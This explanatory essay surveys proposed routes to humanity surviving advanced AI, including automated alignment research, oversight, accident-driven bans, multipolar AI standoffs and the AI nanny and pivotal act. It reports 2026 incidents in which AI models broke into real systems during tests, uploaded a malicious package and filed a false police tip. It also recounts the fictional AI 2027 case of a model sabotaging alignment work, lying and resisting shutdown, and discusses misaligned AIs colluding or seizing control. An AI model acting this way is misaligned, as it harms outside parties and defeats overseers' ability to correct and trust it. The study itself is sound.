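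Another reply is to evaluate the AI doing the research as well as the research itself. Carlsmith's example uses physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can check answers only at the first two. They can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. If it does well there, they have some reason to trust it on the third. This works only if what the model learns in training carries over to new situations and the model is not deliberately misleading its testers.

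Anthropic's recent findings on alignment training give mixed evidence on the first of these conditions. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to give people advice about ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about well-behaved AI, also helped. But training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores without improving results on separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test would have thought that this training had worked.

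In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Together, these findings suggest that alignment training can generalize broadly, but developers cannot yet assume that it will.

Carlsmith also takes some comfort in other industries' need to solve the evaluation problem. A company that wants AI to cure cancer or plan its strategy must be able to tell good work from work that merely looks good, so it has a strong commercial incentive to find better methods of checking. But he accepts that those methods might arrive too late if companies automate AI research long before biology. An error that would only delay a drug trial might also be fatal in alignment.

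The case for automated research also depends on what people would do without it. If MIRI is right that few people can recognize a sound solution, human research could also produce a convincing mistake. Automated research that was somewhat less reliable but a hundred times faster could still be the better choice when time was short, provided people used some of the extra labor to look for errors.

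Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to measure how reliable oversight is. Researchers could give AI agents problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, and compare the agents' conclusions with the known answers. They could also ask non-experts to supervise difficult work with AI help, then have experts check how many errors got through. Such tests would show which methods of supervision catch more mistakes, though they would not settle how well people could supervise research beyond any human expert.

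### When to hand over

The plan can fail while people are supervising AI they don't trust, or afterwards, if they come to trust a misaligned system. Suppose supervision lasts ten years, with a 1% risk of failure each year, and there is a 20% chance that the system people eventually trust is misaligned and destroys humanity. The table compares this baseline with three improvements.

| Version of the plan | Bridge holds | Accepted system is aligned | Humanity survives |
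|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Half the hazard | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Half the chance of accepting a misaligned system | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The same, but the bridge lasts 20 years | 82% | 90% | 74% |

With these numbers, better evaluation helps more than better oversight. But if halving the chance of a mistaken hand-over takes ten more years, most of the benefit disappears, because people spend those years alongside systems they don't trust.

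A long wait is more dangerous here than under a ban because the powerful systems already exist. People would be safer if they stopped making AI more capable while they checked their results, because they would then face no new step hazards. Carlsmith also considers restraint on capability extremely important, because even an excellent automated researcher might not have enough time to finish the work. The bridge may therefore need a pause just before the hand-over, when competitors have the strongest incentive to continue.

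## An accident or near miss that leads to a halt

Competing companies may refuse to pause even when a pause would do the most good, but an accident could change their minds or their governments'. In this combination, an AI system that its developers thought they had aligned, or could control, causes or nearly causes serious harm, and the shock leads to a ban or a pause. Humanity then survives through a cultural plateau that it might never have reached if alignment or oversight had worked better.

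Cappelen and colleagues call accidents one of the most plausible routes to a ban. They also suggest that people might decide to stop after reflecting on the danger, or that AI systems might persuade them to. An accident could make a ban easier by convincing people that the danger is real and by giving rival governments an obvious thing to agree on, such as banning the capability that caused it.

### Which accidents would lead to a ban

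Size is the most obvious factor, since larger accidents are less likely to happen but more likely to persuade people that a ban is needed. For example, if an accident that kills a hundred people has an 80% chance of happening and would lead to a ban 2% of the time, it adds 1.6 percentage points to the chance of a ban. An accident that kills a million people, with a 10% chance of happening and a 60% chance of leading to a ban if it does, adds 6 points. If an accident kills nearly everyone, it is too late for a ban to help.

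It must also be clear that an AI system caused the accident, because people will be tempted to blame human error. And the accident must have no easy fix, because if engineers can remove the feature that caused it, they will do that and carry on. Cappelen and colleagues add that a near miss might be enough if people believed that disaster had been close, and that campaigners for a ban might fake an accident.

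The paper's precedents include the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and the Three Mile Island meltdown of 1979. The meltdown injured nobody, yet according to the paper no one has since built an American nuclear power plant from scratch, though companies did start adding new reactors to existing plants in 2013. However, air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill more than a million, and governments haven't banned cars or polluting devices in general. But people are used to those deaths, and a sudden AI disaster would be harder to ignore.

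None of these reactions has lasted close to a thousand years, but a halt that only has to last until alignment is solved could be much shorter. More than thirty years passed between Three Mile Island and the new American reactors, about the length of the 30-year ban considered earlier.

### The Crucial Scenario

If accidents can lead to a ban, preventing an accident may also prevent a ban. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with their **Crucial Scenario**. In 2030, someone develops an AI system able to destroy a small city, and a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes, and laboratories keep improving AI for another ten years. In 2040, they release a system that can get around the 2030 technology, and it destroys humanity.

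Using safety technology to prevent the accident makes a ban less likely, because a prevented accident persuades nobody to support one. Suppose the world has a 40% chance of adopting a lasting ban if the city is lost and a 5% chance if it is saved, and that without a ban there is a 50% chance that a later system destroys humanity. P(doom) is then 30% if the city is lost and 47.5% if it is saved. The safety technology would improve humanity's odds as well as save the city only if it also cut the risk from the later system, without a ban, from 50% to below about 32%.

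The safety work in the Crucial Scenario does nothing about the later danger, but real safety work might well do better. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, point out that preventing minor accidents teaches people something about preventing catastrophic ones. The scenario also assumes that nobody reacts to the near miss of 2030. If publishing the details of the near miss raised the chance of a ban from 5% to 40%, people could save the city without losing any of the warning's value.

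Cappelen and colleagues recommend adding **accident leveraging** to accident prevention. This means working to raise the chance that an accident or near miss, if one occurs, leads to a ban on dangerous research. For example, campaigners could hold the whole industry responsible instead of a few bad actors. Cappelen and colleagues still support preventing accidents, because preventing a particular accident always avoids its direct harm and may barely affect the chance of a ban.

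They also suggest that supporters of leveraging may have reason to prefer rules that make companies pay for accidents afterwards over rules that require a license before release, partly because licensing would probably prevent more accidents. This suggestion is harder to defend than the rest.

### The doomed rock climber

An earlier paper, *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, raises a more general worry about safety measures that only postpone a failure. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher before she falls, so the fall would kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

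The argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI safety will fail at some point. (A footnote suggests counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be.
3. With safety measures, AI will be more powerful when it first fails than it would be without them.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

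Together, these premises imply that people should not work on AI safety. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, since anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. They consider three kinds of reply.

**Optimism** is the view that failure is not certain, because safety could improve faster than the danger grows. Critics of this view answer with three problems they also raise for lasting oversight: fallible supervisors, the need for near perfection, and periods when new capabilities advance faster than safety methods.

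Mitigation means limiting the damage when AI fails, like putting cushions under a climber. One objection is that harm is harder to undo than to cause. Some measures, though, both prevent failures and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she slipped.

**Holism** is the view that we should consider more than the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it is right, even though it makes the first successful attack much bigger. Other holists think that the benefits of AI outweigh a final disaster, or that people will learn more from a worse failure. The paper presents holism as a challenge to the third premise, but the terrorist example is consistent with that premise. It instead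 counts against the second, because a worse first failure need not mean a worse outcome overall.

The philosophers reply that nobody can be sure the later attacks will happen regardless, because losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. On learning, they argue that if safety measures make one climb end worse, the measures should do the same for every later climb. In a footnote, they consider an exception, in which the first failure with safety measures is bad enough to end all climbing forever, while the failure without them would have been too mild to do so. They call this idea somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive argument against it.

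Safety work makes a ban more likely in this exception, where an accident leads to the ban, and less likely in the Crucial Scenario. Both can be true because the effect depends on how bad the postponed failure is. A failure that would have killed a hundred people might lead to a ban if it is delayed until it kills a hundred thousand, but if it is delayed until it kills everyone, nobody will be left to impose one. Nobody knows how to delay a failure just long enough to cause a ban without killing everyone, and trying to do so would be monstrous.

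The argument also depends on failure being certain, which is much more plausible over thousands of years than over ten. If safety measures have to last only until aligned systems exist, they may never fail, just as the climber might reach a ledge before she falls.

### Objections to waiting for accidents

Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that suitable accidents will come. A small one may look like a fixable glitch, and a very large one may come too late. A misaligned system might also behave well until it was powerful enough to take over, giving no warning. Even if a suitable accident did occur, people will not listen to campaigners who use it to argue for a ban if they did nothing to prevent it.

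They also find the strategy ethically doubtful, since it would make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that may never happen or may be unnecessary. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes a similar objection in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. She imagines a regulator who believes that only an accident could win support for a ban and therefore demands few safety measures. The regulator intends the harm as a way to benefit others, so the victims seem to be a mere means.

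If intended harm is worse than foreseen harm, as some people think, then a regulator who kept the rules loose to promote economic growth would not be using the victims in this way. But then nobody would be trying to produce an accident of the right size. Vredenburgh concludes that if decision-makers accept these moral limits, humanity's survival depends largely on luck.

Cappelen and colleagues reply to Sterri and Skjelbred that leveraging an accident means responding to it effectively, not causing it. They also deny that they support allowing accidents in the morally important sense, which applies mainly to people who are ordinarily expected to help and who know they could have prevented the harm. Their reply to Vredenburgh is mostly about other matters, such as slowly accumulating risk.

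This answer works well for a campaigner who had no power to prevent the accident, but much less well for Vredenburgh's regulator, whose job is to prevent accidents and who therefore seems to fit their description of someone who allows one. Their suggestion about preferring liability to licensing has the same problem. Leveraging is easiest to defend if people try as hard as ever to prevent accidents and prepare to respond to the ones that happen anyway.

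### Unemployment as the warning

Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that mass unemployment caused by AI could serve as the warning instead. Losing millions of jobs would be hard to dismiss as a glitch, and it would bring in trade unions and small businesses that rarely think about AI safety. Sterri and Skjelbred expect workers' movements to coordinate across borders better than a small group of safety specialists could.

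The job losses would have to be sudden. If they came gradually, governments could calm people with small concessions, and workers might blame themselves for failing to retrain. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who want a ban might have to support faster automation for a while and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income. They consider this less objectionable than using accidents to push for a ban, because society generally accepts that firms may replace workers with machines.

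Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge serious risks. Skilled people who lost their jobs might turn to violence, and economic turmoil could bring authoritarian governments to power or increase the danger of war. The plan would also require some safety advocates to speed up automation while others organized the backlash. Sterri and Skjelbred accept that the plan would undermine itself if it became publicly known, which is a problem because they have published it. They leave open whether the two groups could coordinate without the plan becoming known.

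Cappelen and colleagues raise three doubts. They know of no good example of labor unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in a field. The Luddites failed to stop the textile machines, though New Jersey does still forbid drivers to pump their own gasoline. Unrest in one country does little to change policy in another, so a ban in Europe might have no effect on the US or China. AI also becomes harder to give up the faster businesses adopt it.

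The historical record is less discouraging for a temporary ban. Cappelen and colleagues say that unrest has tended to cause delays, and a delay may be all that alignment researchers need. Sterri and Skjelbred hope that alignment research could continue under a labor-led ban until it was safe to lift the ban, though they worry that workers might oppose that research too. A ban meant to protect jobs could also end once governments found a way to compensate workers, even if no one had solved alignment.

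### What the incidents of 2026 changed

A series of near misses in 2026 tested these ideas on a small scale. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

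By Cappelen and colleagues' criteria, none of this was likely to cause a ban. The harm was far less than the loss of a city. The cause was partly human error, although Anthropic judged that its models had also behaved badly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. And the problem was easy to fix by disconnecting the tests from the internet.

Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations but continued developing AI, and released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, a month later.

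One of these cases also shows how easily people can miss a warning. In July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

OpenAI reacted more strongly in September, pausing for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes changes that outlasted the pause. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, the strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI released its next flagship model in mid-November.

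These responses were closer to accident prevention than to leveraging, because the companies made similar incidents less likely and then resumed the race. As in the Crucial Scenario, preventing these incidents may remove some future warnings, but warnings this small had little chance of producing a ban.

The year's other steps toward a slowdown are hard to attribute to accidents. Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's six-week delay, which was longer than OpenAI's pause. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported the employees' appeal for government help with a slowdown on 29 July, the day before Anthropic's first disclosure. People were already calling for a slowdown, though the incidents may have strengthened their case.

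### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

The fictional scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) shows how a near miss could lead all the way to alignment. In it, Agent-4, the best system at an American company called OpenBrain, secretly works against the company. In September 2027, the weaker Agent-3 notices that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as if it had been using its abilities to sabotage them. Tools that examine Agent-4's internal workings also detect thoughts about deception and takeover at odd times.

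OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using Agent-4. The company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. Then someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government sets up a joint committee with the company, and the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. Researchers question isolated copies, catch them in contradictory lies, and gather enough evidence to shut the system down. They restart older models and build Safer-1, which has to reason in plain English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can read its reasoning, so it cannot plot unnoticed. It speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

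By January 2028, researchers have used Safer-1 to test many training methods and have produced Safer-2, which is transparent and aligned. The sequence combines several routes: a near miss leads to a partial halt, oversight keeps a misaligned system in check, and that system helps researchers achieve alignment. The process takes about three months.

Each step could easily have gone differently. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that it is very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4's scheming. In the scenario's other ending, the committee has the same evidence, but two members vote differently and it decides 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 goes on to build a successor that serves its own interests. Cappelen and colleagues would predict this kind of damage from an apparently easy fix.

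The shutdown might fail too. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a different scenario because the group thinks it plausible that Agent-4 would not "go down without a fight". In that scenario, OpenBrain also has two American rivals only a month behind it, so it would lose its lead much sooner if it slowed down.

Even in the original story, OpenBrain loses its lead by December. It recovers because the US government has effectively shut down five American competitors' AI projects and sold most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's supply rises from 20% to 50%. The US and China discuss a joint halt but fail to agree on one, and DeepCent keeps going with a system that is probably misaligned. The near miss leads the US government to slow OpenBrain, but it doesn't produce an international ban.

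Finally, researchers have to solve alignment within weeks of building Safer-1. *AI 202X*, a response to the scenario, quotes its authors as calling this ending's technical assumptions about alignment "optimistic". If each of the five steps (detection, the vote, the shutdown, keeping up with China and alignment) had a 70% chance of success, given that the earlier ones had worked, the whole sequence would have about a 17% chance.

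The leak may be the most instructive step. OpenBrain's leaders already had the safety team's evidence but kept using Agent-4, and they slowed down only after the public and the government learned of it. A near miss that might lead only to a technical fix if the company kept it private could lead to a halt if newspapers reported it.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote this sequence as the most likely way for people to remain in control from a very bad starting point, not as a recommendation. Axios reports that in their later plan they call for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the US and China, which could begin before anyone catches a system like Agent-4.

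## AI systems that hold other AI systems in check

Pauses, bans and supervised research protect humanity in sequence, each lasting until something better is ready. Protections can also work side by side, with some AI systems restraining others. Aligned AIs might stop misaligned ones from doing harm. Misaligned AIs might block one another to keep any rival from taking control. Or people might build an AI of limited power and use it to stop anyone from building stronger ones.

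### Dung's missing route

A future with many superhuman AI systems is **multipolar**, and one that a single system dominates is **unipolar**. Dung argues that some multipolar futures fit none of the four routes well. In one such future, AI keeps growing more capable without limit, so neither plateau holds. Many of the systems are misaligned, so alignment has failed. Some have escaped human control completely, so oversight, which requires people to detect and disable such systems, has failed too. Humanity survives only because many systems have similar power, and others might stop any that tried to take over.

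Dung compares this with the reason no human has destroyed humanity so far. No single person can, and a large group that wanted to kill everyone else would struggle to coordinate. If the same were true of superhuman AIs, people might ideally be as safe as under a plateau, even if AI capabilities kept growing.

In their original paper, Cappelen and colleagues briefly discuss a stable conflict among misaligned AIs. They call it a limit case of oversight and expect new capabilities to upset the balance from time to time. In their reply to Dung, they accept multipolar survival as a fifth route and link it to scalable oversight, with each aligned AI helping to test the next.

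That link covers only part of what Dung describes. It doesn't apply to a standoff among misaligned AIs that have escaped human control, because scalable oversight needs an aligned AI to begin with and people who decide how to use it.

*Success without dignity* suggests that aligning roughly human-level AI with its users' intentions could turn out to be easy and inexpensive, so that aligned systems greatly outnumber misaligned ones. That would help people stop that generation's misaligned systems. People would still have to keep AI aligned as it passed human level, and in games that Engels and colleagues ran, weaker models often failed to contain much stronger ones.

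### One superintelligence or many

Cappelen and colleagues offer a simple model of whether one superintelligence or many would be safer. Let *p* be the chance that any given superintelligence is aligned. With a single superintelligence, humanity survives only if it is aligned, so the chance of survival is *p*. With many, a share *p* of them will be aligned. If all the superintelligences bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones end up with roughly a share *p* of the resources, and humanity survives on that share.

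*The polarity problem*, a separate draft paper by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, uses a similar example in which *p* is 10%. With one superintelligence, humanity has a 10% chance of getting everything and a 90% chance of disaster. With many, a tenth of them are on humanity's side.

Cappelen and colleagues point out that people who dislike risk will prefer a guaranteed tenth of the resources to a one-in-ten chance of all of them. If the value of resources rises with their square root, a tenth of them is worth about 32% as much as all of them, while a one-in-ten chance of all of them is worth only 10% as much. If only humanity's survival matters, having many AIs is better even for people who don't dislike risk, because in the model humanity is certain to survive with many AIs and has a 10% chance with one.

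This result depends on each AI's alignment being largely independent of the others'. If ten AIs each have an independent 10% chance of being aligned, there is a 65% chance that at least one is. With fifty, the chance is over 99%. But if every developer uses similar training methods, those methods may work for all the systems or for none. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the AIs are aligned and a 90% chance that none is, and humanity gains nothing from having many.

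### War

Cappelen and colleagues themselves name three weaknesses in the model. The first is that the AIs might fight. In reply to another critic, they observe that states keep the peace partly because each fears the damage its rivals could do. AIs of similar power might deter one another in the same way, although humanity probably could not deter any of them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry that people could become civilian casualties in a long war between AIs.

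If such a war would kill everyone, a single AI is safer only when the chance of war is above 1 − *p*. That threshold is 90% if *p* is 10%, and 20% if *p* is 80%. The case for having many AIs is therefore weaker for someone who places more trust in alignment methods.

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) concludes that competition among many AIs is better for humanity than one dominant AI in every possible final scenario. This conclusion is too strong, since a single aligned AI is better than a war that nobody survives.

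The comparison also depends on the time horizon. Creating a single dominant AI is mostly a step hazard, or one-time risk, while a standoff among many AIs is a state hazard, because war could break out in any year. If the chance of a fatal war is 0.1% a year, humanity has only a 5% chance of surviving for three thousand years, half its chance under a single AI when *p* is 10%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many AIs, but they accept that the risk of lasting conflict could make creating a single AI safer.

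Even AIs that do exactly what their owners want could start a war. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that the first AGIs will take orders. If these AGIs spread widely, whoever orders an attack first will probably win, by hiding an AGI while it rapidly improves its intelligence and weapons. A vicious person's obedient AI would be aligned with its owner but not with humanity, so it would count as misaligned in the bargaining model.

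### A lone attacker

The second weakness is that misaligned AIs might find it easy to destroy humanity even with aligned AIs around. Suppose ten of a hundred superintelligences are aligned, and each of the other 90 has an independent 1% chance of destroying humanity at some point. Humanity's chance of surviving is 0.99 to the power 90, or about 40%. If each misaligned AI has a 2.5% chance, humanity does about as badly as with a single AI. A larger population is more likely to include some aligned AIs, but it also tends to include more possible attackers.

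An early leader could also eliminate its rivals before they could protect themselves or anyone else. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this with three lengths of time: how long the first AI needs to prepare an attack, how long the second needs to prepare a defence, and how far the second lags behind the first. The first AI wins, and the world becomes unipolar, if:

attack time < lag time + defence time

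Suppose the lag is about 15 days, the attack takes about 30 and the defence about 3. The defender is ready after about 18 days, well before the attack. Given the spread of values Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%. If the lag is about 60 days and the attack takes about 6, a single winner is almost certain.

They think the second case is closer to what people should expect. Attackers have the advantage in computer security when neither side has invested much, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw the defender has missed. With enough investment, a defender can find and fix nearly all the flaws, and the advantage may shift. Still, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that both the defence and the lag will probably take longer than the attack. They therefore prefer a multipolar future but give reasons to expect a unipolar one.

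More competitors would shorten the lag, but they would also make it harder for the leading developer to pause. A company that is far ahead has time to stop for safety work. However, if it builds a misaligned AI, its long lead makes it less likely that another AI will be ready to resist.

The model is also about AIs defending themselves, but aligned AIs would have to defend people too. People are vulnerable to things that do not harm software, such as an engineered virus, and a misaligned AI would not have to protect anyone from them.

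### The cost of being aligned

The third weakness is the **alignment tax**, the loss of capability that may come with making a system safe. If a tenth of the AIs are aligned but each has half the bargaining power of a misaligned one, their share of resources falls from 10% to about 5%, which would probably still be enough for humanity to survive.

A tax on growth is much worse. Suppose the aligned AIs start with 10% of resources and increase them by 2% a year, while the misaligned AIs increase theirs by 3%. The aligned share falls to 4% after a century and to less than a thousandth of 1% after a thousand years. Humanity might still survive if the agreements that protected it remained in force, but the aligned AIs would have almost no power to enforce them.

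Together, these weaknesses leave Cappelen and colleagues unsure which future is better for humanity. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls the choice "a real dilemma" for a somewhat different reason. Nobody can predict how many superintelligent systems would interact, but a single one would have absolute power over humanity, which would greatly tempt anyone able to abuse it. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) stresses that with only one system, everything also depends on aligning it and keeping it aligned while it improves itself.

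### When none of the AIs is aligned

In a standoff among misaligned AIs, *p* is zero, and humanity's share in the bargaining model is also zero. Bargaining protects people when some of the AIs are on their side, but an agreement among only misaligned AIs could be fatal to humanity, because the AIs would no longer need to block one another and could divide up everything people own.

Dung's scenario therefore requires that the AIs do not coordinate much, which may be harder to rely on with AIs than with people. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* suggests that AI systems could share their models of the world and negotiate a common set of goals. That proposal concerns systems that serve people, but misaligned ones could do the same. A balance among AIs also helps people only if people are part of it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by Carlsmith, warns that many misaligned systems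 could compete with one another and still leave humans permanently without power.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humanity to a small state that gains influence by joining a coalition. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects that no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He thinks unaligned AIs will mostly join society and campaign for legal rights. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that peace may be more likely if people treat AIs as partners and give them rights.

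*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned and greedy superintelligence that chooses between trading with people and stealing from them. If people can punish theft, it trades. If it is too strong to punish but has to compete with rival AIs for what people produce, it takes less than it could. Even an AI with no long-term stake in humanity has a reason to hold back, because it cannot steal goods that people have not made yet. People become worse off as each of these protections disappears, and they do badly when none are left.

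This assumes that people produce something the AIs want. If AIs could make everything more cheaply themselves, they would have little reason to compete for human output, and the land and energy that people use might be worth more to them than the people.

### The AI nanny

The remaining possibility is to prevent the dangerous population from forming. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Goertzel proposed building an AI to watch over the world while people work out how to create superintelligence safely. He calls the creation of superintelligence the Singularity, a runaway advance in intelligence and technology. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, a 2012 journal paper, also considers a nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

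The nanny would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Goertzel describes it as only mildly superhuman, though also as far above humans as humans are above apes, which does not sound mild. Its built-in goals would include:

- preventing technologies that threaten its ability to do its job
- helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity
- not changing its own goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence
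- not doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance
- handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years

Goertzel argues that people cannot practically stop technology from advancing, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and that humans are becoming less able to monitor it. He considers a permanent limit on new technology undesirable, so he thinks the AI nanny should be temporary. His argument also depends on a nanny being much easier to build than a safe superintelligence.

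According to *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed that premise, arguing that making a nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel thinks the hardest of those problems is keeping an AI's goals stable while it radically redesigns itself, and the nanny would not redesign itself that way. But someone still has to specify its goals correctly. Goertzel would instruct it to stay open to the possibility that it has misunderstood them, though he admits that it could misunderstand this instruction too.

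The nanny would also have to work for a long time. If its chance of failing is 0.1% a year, it has an 18% chance of failing within 200 years. For a 90% chance of lasting that long, its yearly chance of failing must be about one in 1,900. Like the international ban, it also needs a sound test for when to end, since it is supposed to hand the world to a more intelligent AI that somebody has judged to be safe.

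### One decisive act

Yudkowsky has described a different use for a limited AI. It would carry out what he and others call a **pivotal act**, a single large action that moves humanity off a dangerous path. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. The system would need to do only one job, whereas the nanny would have to govern wisely for two centuries.

According to *What are "pivotal acts"?*, the AI must do exactly what its makers want, and it must be powerful enough for the job but not so powerful that nobody can align it. In a passage quoted in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky argues that any AI able to stop all others is too powerful to be harmless by default. Its makers would therefore have to align it well enough to trust it with a dangerous task.

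The effect of burning the world's GPUs might last only the decade or so that Scher and colleagues expect rebuilding to take, unless the AI also kept watch afterwards.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch opposes the plan in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), mainly because of what would happen before anyone carried it out. A company that planned to shut down its competitors by force would frighten them into racing harder. It would have trouble working with other institutions, and it would have to hire people willing to sabotage others' property, who might later turn on one another or on the company. Once the company had a suitable AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anybody could stop them.

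Critch agrees that unsafe AI projects could cause extinction, but argues this doesn't mean the first company to align an AI must stop the others itself. On the way to AGI, a company will probably develop surprising capabilities. It can show them to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate AI. Critch even supports developing ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, as long as AI companies are not the ones planning to do it.

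*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch's follow-up, suggests spreading the work among many states and companies. They might gradually make the internet far more secure and install devices that could use an electromagnetic pulse to disable computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied that this plan sounded gentler only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. Another commenter added that software complex enough to recognize a rogue AI would probably be complex enough for that AI to hack.

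One commenter on Critch's first essay objected that Critch had shown only that acting alone is difficult, not that it is harder than getting all the major governments to act together. Critch replied that the commenter was ignoring the harm done by intending to act alone. Both points seem right. MIRI's draft treaty avoids a secret plan by one company but needs the international agreement that the pivotal act was meant to make unnecessary.

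A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposed a less violent act, using AGI to create fast-running copies of the best human thinkers' minds. If the copies thought a hundred times faster than people, they could do a century's work in a year. This resembles the plan for genetically engineered geniuses, without the wait for them to grow up. It would not by itself stop anyone from building dangerous AI.

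A government could attempt the act instead of a company. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) examines Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal for the United States to build superintelligence first and use its lead to impose a safety regime. The proposal seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war beforehand, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable harm. A US monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator take power there. Critch's worries about fear and racing apply even more strongly here because the frightened competitor has nuclear weapons.

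### Alignment before the plateau

An AI nanny or a pivotal act reverses the usual order of the calculation, because someone must align the AI that enforces the halt before the halt can begin. That AI only needs to be aligned well enough to do a limited job safely. The harder problem of aligning superintelligence can wait until the halt is in place.

Suppose governments have a 10% chance of agreeing to a halt without such help. Suppose also that, if they fail, there is a 40% chance that someone aligns a suitable AI, and a 50% chance that this AI then stops every other project. The total chance of a halt is 10% + (90% × 40% × 50%), or 28%. If the chance of aligning the enforcer is only 20%, the total falls to 19%. Forecasters would therefore have to estimate the chance of solving this part of the alignment problem before they could fill in the row for a cultural plateau.

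Such a halt may not strictly count as a plateau, because an AI that controls the world's robots or can destroy all advanced chips is very likely extremely powerful itself. People would experience the result as a ban, but they would survive only because the AI enforcing it was aligned.

AI might also bring about a ban without using force. In a path that Cappelen and colleagues call **AI persuasion**, future systems would overcome the usual obstacles to a ban by convincing people to stop the research. They cite Peter Salib, who argues that AI systems will not want to improve themselves, for example because a more powerful successor might not share their goals.

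An AI with that motive could support a ban without being aligned with people, so this path does not depend on alignment coming first. But an AI able to persuade every major government to give up a technology they badly want could probably persuade them to do other things too. A misaligned AI might argue sincerely, and even correctly, that its successors would be dangerous, and ask for a ban that left it running.

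## Whether joined routes break the four-way division

Cappelen and colleagues' calculation is easiest to interpret if the four routes and doom form a **partition**, meaning that every possible future falls into exactly one of them. They don't form a partition if some futures fit two of them or none. The six combinations are a good test because most of them need more than one protection.

### A ban on the impossible

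Cappelen and colleagues discuss one kind of overlap. Suppose scientific barriers make extremely powerful AI impossible to build, and humanity, not knowing this, bans the research. One could call the result a technical plateau, a cultural plateau or both. They think the choice makes no difference to the estimate, and they explain why in a footnote about a desert island.

A castaway can leave the island only on a boat from company 1 or company 2. Both companies send one, and she boards company 1's. In a narrow sense only company 1 saved her, because she took its boat, but in a broad sense company 2 did too, because its boat also came. Anyone estimating her chances beforehand can ignore this distinction and needs to know only how likely company 1 is to send a boat, and how likely company 2 is to send one if company 1 doesn't.

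Suppose each company has an independent 50% chance of sending a boat. If we consider company 1 first, it rescues her 50% of the time, company 2 rescues her 25% of the time, and she stays stranded the other 25%. If we consider company 2 first, their percentages swap but she is still stranded 25% of the time, so the order only affects how much credit each company gets.

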